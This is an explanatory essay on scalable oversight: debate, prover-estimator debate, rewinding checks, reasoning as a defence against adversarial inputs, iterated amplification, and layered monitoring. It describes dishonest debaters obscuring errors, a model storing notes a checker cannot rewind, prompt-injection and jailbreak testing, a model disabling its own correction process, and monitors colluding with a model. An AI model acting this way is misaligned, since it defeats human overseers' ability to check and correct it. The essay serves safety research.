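Debate is another way to break a large question into parts that a person can judge. Two AI systems argue over an answer. In the recursive form, one debater divides its claim into smaller claims, the other chooses one to dispute, and they repeat this until the dispute is simple enough for a human to settle. The human might only have to check which version of a software library a program uses, instead of reading the entire program.

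A dishonest debater can exploit this procedure by spreading an argument over so many parts that nobody can tell which one is wrong. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime. But the honest debater would have to find a factor to choose the right interval, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for large enough numbers.

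The search only needs to cover factors up to the square root, so exactly one interval contains a factor. With ten intervals a round, an honest debater who picks at random has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the right interval in all six of the first six rounds. A number with hundreds of digits takes far more rounds. More copies of the honest debater wouldn't help, because they would all know that the argument is wrong but none could say where.

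Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that amplification has the same weakness, and that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020. An earlier form of debate avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring a debater to write out its full argument in steps that a human can check. But this gives up the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that debaters need to explore only a small part of the argument.

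### Prover-estimator debate

The new protocol, which first appeared in June 2025, doesn't require the honest debater to find the error. One debater, the *prover*, divides a claim into sub-claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that sub-claim, and a human judges the final sub-claim.

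Let p be the estimator's probability for a claim, and let a be 1 if the prover calls it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. Apart from a factor that raises the stakes each round, the prover receives

a(v − p),

where v is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The estimator loses the same amount. In every round but the last, v comes from the estimator's own forecast for the next set of sub-claims, so the payment tests whether successive forecasts are consistent. In the last round, v comes from the human.

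Take the number that isn't prime, with ten intervals. The estimator forecasts that exactly one interval contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. This gives the main claim a probability of zero and each sub-claim a probability of 90%. If the prover can't tell the intervals apart either, it may pick one at random and say that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten it gains 0.1, and otherwise it loses 0.9. Its average gain is

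0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Dividing the interval again doesn't help the prover, because the estimator can give each of the ten new parts a probability of 99%. The prover therefore gains nothing from an obfuscated argument, even though nobody has found the factor.

Now suppose the number is prime and an honest prover uses the same ten intervals. A dishonest estimator can make the same forecasts as before. This time the estimator is wrong by 100 percentage points about the main claim but by only 10 points about each sub-claim, so the prover gains little by pointing to any one of them. The protocol can't distinguish the sound argument from the unsound one, so it rejects both.

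This is why the conclusion must not hinge on tiny changes in the probabilities of sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most

ρε.

The bound has to hold however the errors are correlated. In their example, two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, so the conclusion is that most studies do. Overturning it requires reversing one sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of those in favour. In the worst case, the conclusion is therefore certain to be wrong once each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, which gives ρ = 4.

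The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds and ρ depends on the structure of the argument. If a conclusion needs all three of its sub-claims to be true, one error is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 3. If it needs only a majority of them, and all three are true, overturning it takes two simultaneous errors, and ρ is 1.5. Over six rounds, ρ^d is 729 for the first argument and about 11 for the second.

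If the argument is stable and the prover can answer every sub-claim, an honest prover can win against any estimator. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so when the human or a later forecast exposes a false estimate, the prover gains more than it lost in earlier rounds. An honest estimator can avoid losing to a dishonest prover even if the argument is unstable. Instability can therefore make the protocol miss some true answers, but it doesn't make the protocol accept false ones. The prover needs just one stable argument, so it could prove that a number is prime without using intervals, if there is a stable way to do so.

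In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. The corrected theorem is still practical only when q, the number of sub-claims per round, is small, because its bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q). That factor is 512 for three sub-claims and over a billion for ten.

The guarantee against a dishonest prover also holds only on average over questions, so the protocol could still fail on a rare input. And the protocol treats the human's final judgements as correct, so an input that reliably misleads the human would make the whole debate fail, which is the problem security amplification was supposed to solve.

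### Rewinding the model

Debate also assumes that one of the debaters is honest. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption by having the checker rewind the AI model, which can't be done with a person. The checker saves the model's state, asks a question, and restores the saved state so that the model has no memory of having answered.

The method applies to a long computation that makes many queries to a judge, such as a human, a classifier or a database. The model prepares an encoded record of the whole computation, including the judge's supposed answers. The checker reads only a few entries and rewinds the model before asking for each one. The model therefore has no access to the checker's other requests, so it can't adapt its answers to them and has to act as if it had committed to a single record. The checker tests whether this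 record is consistent and then puts a random sample of the recorded questions to the real judge.

A sample is enough only if the computation is *ε-robust*, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the judge's answers change. If a consistent record leads to a false output, more than a fraction ε of its answers must be wrong. The chance that t random checks miss all of them is then at most

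(1 − ε)^t.

With ε = 10%, 44 checks bring this below 1%, whether the computation queried the judge a thousand times or a billion. The argument about prime numbers fails the test because one wrong interval changes the conclusion. Robustness prevents a dishonest model from hiding a decisive error in one place, much as stability does in prover-estimator debate.

In the full protocol, an honest model always passes, and a false output passes with probability at most one third, even if the model has unlimited computing power. Ten runs reduce this bound to about 1 in 59,000, because the checker makes fresh random choices each time and the rewound model can't learn from earlier runs. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind. The analysis also leaves out the resources needed to save and restore a large model.

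The protocol can tolerate some mistakes by the judge. Suppose a computation takes a majority vote of the judge's answers, and 80% of them should be "yes". If the judge wrongly says "no" on 10% of all the questions, 70% of the answers are still "yes" and the output is right. That is 20 points above the 50% threshold, which leaves a margin for the random checks to rely on. But if a misleading input causes the judge to wrongly say "no" on 40% of the questions, the output becomes "no" and the protocol certifies it. The protocol proves only that the computation gives this output with this judge, who may be wrong. Guan and colleagues also model the judge as a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question, but human judges aren't that consistent.

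A test of the protocol used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw six pixels at a time and recognised the digit in 59.4% of random views. The computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million views of one picture, but the checker needed only 74 to 80 calls to the judge. At the largest size, the checker took about an eighth as long as counting all the votes directly, but the model's side of the work took about 60 times as long as a direct count.

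This experiment tested how much work the protocol takes more than how useful it is. Guan and colleagues chose pictures with a clear majority, and they point out that the checker could have estimated the result itself by sampling about as many views. The protocol becomes necessary when later questions depend on earlier answers, or when the computation does more with the answers than count them.

### More computation against adversarial inputs

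A simpler defence is to let one model reason for longer. This might change which answer the model favours on a given input, which extra votes can't do. In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues reported tests of this idea on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*. They varied how much computation the models used for reasoning and how much effort the attacker made. They didn't specially train the models against the attacks or warn them what to expect.

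On tasks with clear rules, more reasoning usually lowered the success rate of attacks, in many cases to nearly zero. The tasks included arithmetic problems with misleading text added, and questions about web pages that contained planted instructions. Stronger attacks succeeded more often at any given level of reasoning, so the defender needed more reasoning to resist them.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between each took about 16. Extra reasoning therefore roughly doubled the number of attempts people needed to find a bad input, far less than the exponential growth in difficulty that Christiano hoped for.

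The trend had several exceptions. A little extra reasoning sometimes made an attack more successful, apparently because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instructions. Some attacks worked by getting the model to reason less, and o1-mini was more vulnerable to these than o1-preview. Attackers with direct access to a model's internal representations could remain effective even at the highest levels of reasoning tested.

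The most important exception involved ambiguous rules. When an automated attacker could reword a harmful request, Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence that more reasoning helped. The attacker often found a version that the model could answer without clearly breaking its rules, while still giving an answer relevant to the original request. They attributed this to a mismatch between the model's rules and the grader's standard of harm, not to a failure of robustness. Longer reasoning can't settle what a rule should have been, though it can help a model apply the rule to an unfamiliar case.

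## Alternating reliability and capability amplification

Voting reduces the capability of a group of agents, and capability amplification reduces its reliability. Christiano hoped that alternating the two would eventually produce an agent both more capable and more reliable than the initial agent. Security amplification would be another step in the cycle.

### One full round

Each round starts with a fast agent that fails with probability ε.

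| Step | Capability | Error rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent discuss and vote | Falls | Falls | Slower |
| A person consults many such groups | Rises | Rises | Much slower |
| A fast model learns to reproduce the result | Falls | Rises, unless the model learns perfectly | Fast again |

The new model then replaces the first agent, and the next round begins.

Christiano's ALBA code holds the vote before it applies HCH, so each agent that a person consults is a small voting group. This order makes the system more reliable. Suppose a system needs 1,000 correct calls, each call fails with a very small probability ε, and voting works as well as it can. If three copies vote on every call, the system fails with probability of about 1,000 × 3ε², or 3,000ε². If three complete systems vote only at the end, they fail with probability of about 3 × (1,000ε)², or 3,000,000ε². Both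 arrangements take 3,000 calls, but the first fails a thousand times less often.

### The favourable case

Christiano thought the cycle was almost guaranteed to work if voting squares the error in this way and the first agent is reliable enough. Voting reduces capability somewhat, and the builder restores it with a number of capability rounds that doesn't depend on ε. These rounds therefore multiply the error rate by a fixed factor, while the vote divides it by 1/(3ε), which grows as ε shrinks.

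Suppose three capability rounds make up for the lost capability and each uses ten calls. Together they multiply the error rate by 1,000, so a whole cycle turns ε into 3,000ε². This is an improvement only if

3,000ε² < ε, or ε < 1/3,000.

Each cycle squares the ratio between the error rate and this threshold. A small difference at the start therefore becomes a very large one.

| Cycles | Starting 10% below the threshold | Starting 10% above it |
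|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% | 0.037% |
| 1 | 0.027% | 0.040% |
| 2 | 0.022% | 0.049% |
| 3 | 0.014% | 0.071% |
| 4 | 0.0062% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 0.0011% | 0.70% |
| 6 | 0.00004% | 15% |

If the agent is not reliable enough, the builder can add a second level of voting. Two levels turn an error rate of ε into about 27ε⁴. They also reduce capability twice as much as one level does, so the builder needs six rounds of capability amplification, which multiply the error rate by a million. The full cycle lowers the error rate if 27,000,000ε⁴ is less than ε, which means that ε must be below 1/300, ten times the limit with one level of voting.

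### The balance condition

Good agents may not always recognise a bad proposal, so Christiano expected a vote to divide the error rate by a constant factor instead of squaring it. In his model, a reliability step divides the error rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, while a capability step multiplies the error rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′.

After a reliability steps and b capability steps, capability has changed by bΔ′ − aΔ, and the error rate is R′^b / R^a times what it was. Capability rises if

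a/b < Δ′/Δ,

and the error rate falls if

a/b > log R′ / log R.

Some mix of steps satisfies both requirements exactly when log R′ / log R is less than Δ′/Δ. Rearranging gives Christiano's condition:

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

With logarithms to base 10, the right-hand side is the capability lost through voting for each tenfold cut in errors. The left-hand side is the capability gained through the other step for each tenfold rise in errors. The builder makes progress when this gain is larger than the loss.

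For example, let R = 5, Δ = 2, R′ = 10 and Δ′ = 4. Voting lowers capability by 2/log 5, or about 2.86 units, for each tenfold cut in errors. The capability step adds 4 units for each tenfold rise in errors, so the condition holds, but it would fail if Δ′ were 2.5. The table shows the results of combining three capability steps with different numbers of reliability steps.

| Reliability steps | Error rate multiplied by | Change in capability if Δ′ = 4 | Change in capability if Δ′ = 2.5 |
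|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | +6 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | +4 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.32 | +2 | −2.5 |
| 6 | 0.064 | 0 | −4.5 |

Five reliability steps and three capability steps improve both properties when Δ′ is 4. When Δ′ is 2.5, no combination of the two kinds of step, of any length, improves both. Four reliability steps even make the agent both less capable and less reliable.

Christiano considered the condition quite plausible but far from certain. He added that capability amplification must also be efficient enough to supply the rewards for semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the overseer scores only some of the agent's actions.

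The calculation treats the four numbers as constants, but R may change. In the earlier example where one bad proposal in ten convinced every good agent, the second vote nearly tripled the error rate. R had fallen below 1 by then, and further voting increased the error rate again. The condition also assumes that capability lies on a single scale where gains and losses add up. A group that loses its ability to translate but gets better at arithmetic doesn't fit on such a scale.

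### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Christiano thought that a scheme like ALBA needs reliability amplification if the fast model learns by imitation, alone or combined with reinforcement learning. An imitator copies the amplified system's failures, and the next capability amplification step multiplies them.

Pure reinforcement learning already provides some of this protection, because training averages over many judgements, much as a vote does. An overseer that fails 1% of the time changes an action's average score by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model that maximises the average still avoids terrible actions.

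This works only if the overseer's failures on a given action are random. If the overseer approves of a particular terrible action every time, its average approval is 1, and the model learns to prefer it. A model trained by imitation would take that action only as often as the amplified system does. Reinforcement learning therefore protects against occasional errors but can make consistent ones much more common.

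Imitation can also remove some random errors. Suppose the amplified system answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and the fast model learns these frequencies. If the model always outputs its most probable answer, it will answer that question correctly every time. This amounts to a plurality vote over the training examples and has the same limits.

### Floors set by people and training

Christiano noted that the reliability of the human and of the learning procedure limits how reliable the final agent can be. Let b be the error that people and distillation add in each cycle. In the favourable case, the error rate after one cycle is 3,000ε² + b, and it settles at

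ε = (1 − √(1 − 12,000b)) / 6,000.

If b is one in 100,000, the error rate settles at about 1.03 in 100,000. If b is above 1/12,000, the formula has no solution, and the error rate grows from cycle to cycle no matter how reliable the first agent was. Von Neumann's unreliable vote counters had a similar threshold.

The limit on people is much stricter than 1/12,000. With three capability rounds of ten calls each, one person combines the final answers, ten people prepare those answers, and a hundred prepare the answers those ten use. If any mistake by these 111 people spoils the result, each must fail less than about once in 1.3 million decisions, even with perfect distillation. The same limit applies to distillation alone if the builder trains a new model after every round. A procedure that tolerates some mistakes would relax both limits.

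The example with R = 5 has no such threshold, because each cycle turns an error rate of ε into 0.32ε + b. The error rate then settles at b/0.68, or about 1.5b. If people and training add 1% per cycle, the error rate can't stay below about 1.5%.

Builders can't avoid the training error by leaving out distillation, because the computation needed would grow too quickly. Five levels of three-agent votes use 243 copies of the agent for every answer, before any capability amplification. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed", since less careful developers would build faster systems. The extra copies can help with training, but the finished agent has to run without them.

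### Yudkowsky's critique

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a critique of Christiano's approach together with Christiano's replies. One of Yudkowsky's main objections, like the critic's objection to meta-execution, was that harmless parts can make a harmful whole.

He imagined people who each work for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how such a group could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. If nobody in the group has time to understand the method, the understanding can exist only in a larger process that the members carry out without understanding it. None of them could tell whether that process was using the method for good or ill.

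Christiano agreed that aligned parts are not enough. He thought systems become misaligned when something in them optimises for the wrong result. He planned to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can divide intellectual work, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

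The objection affects the error bound for the cycle. The chance that at least one of k agents fails is at most kε, but this limits the system's failure rate only if the system works whenever all its agents do. If well-behaved agents can combine badly, the system has another source of error that doesn't shrink with ε. Voting won't remove this error if the members of every group combine in the same bad way.

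Yudkowsky also asked how quickly the guarantees weaken when imitation is inexact. He saw little danger in a model that behaved exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower, but he expected no protection if the model only passed for human in conversation, because it could still do harm in any way that people fail to notice. The total variation distance in Christiano's problem statement avoids this difficulty in theory. If an imitator is within ε of a person by that measure, its chance of doing anything harmful on one task, noticeable or not, is at most ε higher than the person's. But conversation can't establish that ε is very small, since a failure that occurs once in a million tasks will rarely appear in a test of a thousand.

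Christiano's approach didn't depend on perfect imitation, which he accepted wasn't plausible. He expected imperfect imitators to make mistakes everywhere and so be less competent, but he wanted to ensure that none of those mistakes involved working towards a harmful goal. This required ways to oversee a model's reasoning and to make the model reliable. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

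The exchange also covered a method close to voting among separately trained agents. The builder trains a million predictors of human behaviour, finds cases where they disagree, checks those cases against real people, and removes the predictors that do badly. Yudkowsky considered a dishonest predictor that reserves one millionth of its probability for harmful messages. Each real message multiplies its odds against an honest predictor by 1 − 10⁻⁶, so a million messages reduce them by a factor of about 2.7, and seven million by about 1,000. He estimated that the builder would need 14 million messages to sort through a million predictors. If each message takes a person a day, that is about 38,000 years of work.

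Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer method would need only a constant number of messages for each bad predictor. But he had become pessimistic about large ensembles of this kind and more optimistic about inspecting and verifying models. In a later exchange, he explained why average performance wasn't enough. Developers can correct most errors by training on the situations where they occur, but they can't correct a model if its one failure is to disable the correction process.

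### The 2018 experiments

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the capability half of the cycle. They trained a neural network, X, on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest distance between two points in a 64-point graph. Instead of a human, a hand-coded algorithm broke each question into easier ones. A second neural network learned to imitate this algorithm so that it could break down most of the questions, and X learned to predict the whole system's answers.

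X learned all five tasks, though at worst it learned somewhat more slowly than a network trained directly on correct answers. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas the new method used the hand-coded algorithm only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. The new method needed about twice as much computation for each question.

The experiments recorded error growth on one task, which was to apply a permutation (a fixed rearrangement of up to 64 items) as many as 63 times. To apply it 40 times, the system used X to get the result of 20 applications, then used X again to apply it 20 more times from there. Christiano and colleagues found that at each depth of this process, the combined system was slightly less accurate than X was one level down, because it needed several correct answers from X. X was always less accurate than the combined system it was learning to imitate.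 The theory predicts both losses, the first from composition and the second from distillation.

If X had added a 1% error at each of the five levels and nothing had corrected it, about 27% of the answers at the deepest level would have been wrong. Christiano and colleagues describe a slight loss between levels. But their graphs show accuracy during training, and the researchers made the task harder whenever X predicted at least 85% of its targets correctly, which temporarily lowered accuracy. The graphs therefore show that errors spread between levels, but they don't give a constant rate of growth.

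The training method also differed from the original ALBA proposal, which used a sequence of separate agents. X kept learning at every level at once, so improvements on easy questions also improved the training data for harder ones. An agent that had stopped training would keep passing the same errors to its successors. For greater stability, the combined system used an average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one.

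The system didn't take a majority vote, but some of its procedures made similar corrections. It could return a question mark when the answers to its smaller questions were inconsistent. On the shortest-path task, it compared two candidates for the next point, rejected any that didn't connect to the current one, and used distance estimates from X to choose between them if both were valid. The experiments also left out human error, because the hand-coded algorithm always broke questions down as intended and the most basic questions always received correct answers.

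MAKER later combined task division with voting over a million moves, but it didn't train a new model on the results, so it didn't test whether reliability survives distillation. Sunkaraneni and colleagues proved a bound for long tasks that adds up the failure rates of the steps and holds even when earlier steps affect later ones. If a hundred-step task may fail 1% of the time, each step can therefore fail 0.01% of the time. This gives the builder a target, but it isn't evidence that a repeated cycle of amplification and training can meet it.

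### From voting to inspection

Descriptions of the cycle published after 2018 gave inspection a larger role. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes a version called imitative amplification, in which a model, M, learns to imitate Amp(M), a person answering questions with M's help. Whenever the training target changes, Amp(M) checks M for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour by using tools that reveal M's internal workings and by testing M on inputs designed to make it fail. If Amp(M) finds a problem, the developers can fix the model or try a different approach.

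An inspection can improve reliability, as a vote does. If 1% of training runs produce a bad model, and the inspection catches 80% of bad models and passes all good ones, only about 0.2% of the models that pass are bad. This is a fivefold reduction (R = 5) with almost no loss of capability. However, a second inspection with the same tools will probably miss the same bad models. Hubinger notes that the overseer is always at least as strong as the systems M learned to imitate, but M could still become stronger than those systems. Even a model weaker than the overseer might be able to hide its deception.

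The amplified system doesn't have to be a perfect inspector. Christiano argued that if it fails at 10% of its inspections, 10% of the tests are useless, but this doesn't mean the model under test fails 10% of the time. Repeating the tests can therefore turn good average performance into protection against rare failures. A critic objected that an inspector could do well on average and still fail on the one model that matters. Christiano replied that about half of the inspector's training tasks would be inspections of the current model, so it couldn't fail those and still do well on average. The critic pointed out that an inspector that did well at most stages of training could still leave a bad model at others.

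### What a recent oversight plan keeps

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. One part of the plan, *amplified oversight*, uses AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. It aims for feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all of an AI system's reasons for its answer and had unlimited time to reflect. For example, a second AI system could help a lawyer check a contract of several thousand pages by pointing out a few doubtful lines to read.

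The plan thus keeps Christiano's idea of reducing hard questions to ones that a person can answer. It mentions iterated amplification only briefly and focuses most heavily on debate, because debate can be analysed mathematically and parts of it can be tested on current models. The results it reviews are mixed. When a weak AI judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly improve on asking the judge directly. In another study, training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. The plan also lists obfuscated arguments as an open problem. Two months later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with them.

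Shah and colleagues recognise that people may be consistently wrong even about simple questions. They suggest modelling and correcting for these biases, which addresses errors that more votes would only repeat. They also discuss combining ratings from people and AI systems, either by having both rate every example or assigning each example to one of them. Having both rate every example is similar to voting, but its purpose is to combine different strengths rather than repeat one judgement.

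For systems that turn out to be misaligned anyway, the plan relies on layers of defence. Developers limit what a model can access, a monitor that uses little compute checks its outputs, and stronger monitors examine the suspicious ones. The monitors may themselves be AI systems, so their failures need not be independent of the model's. If a model attempts something harmful in 1% of cases and a separate monitor misses a tenth of those attempts, harmful attempts get through in 0.1% of cases. If the monitor cooperates with the model and reports nothing, they get through in the full 1%. Shah and colleagues therefore want safety arguments based on monitoring to hold even when the monitors might collude with the model.
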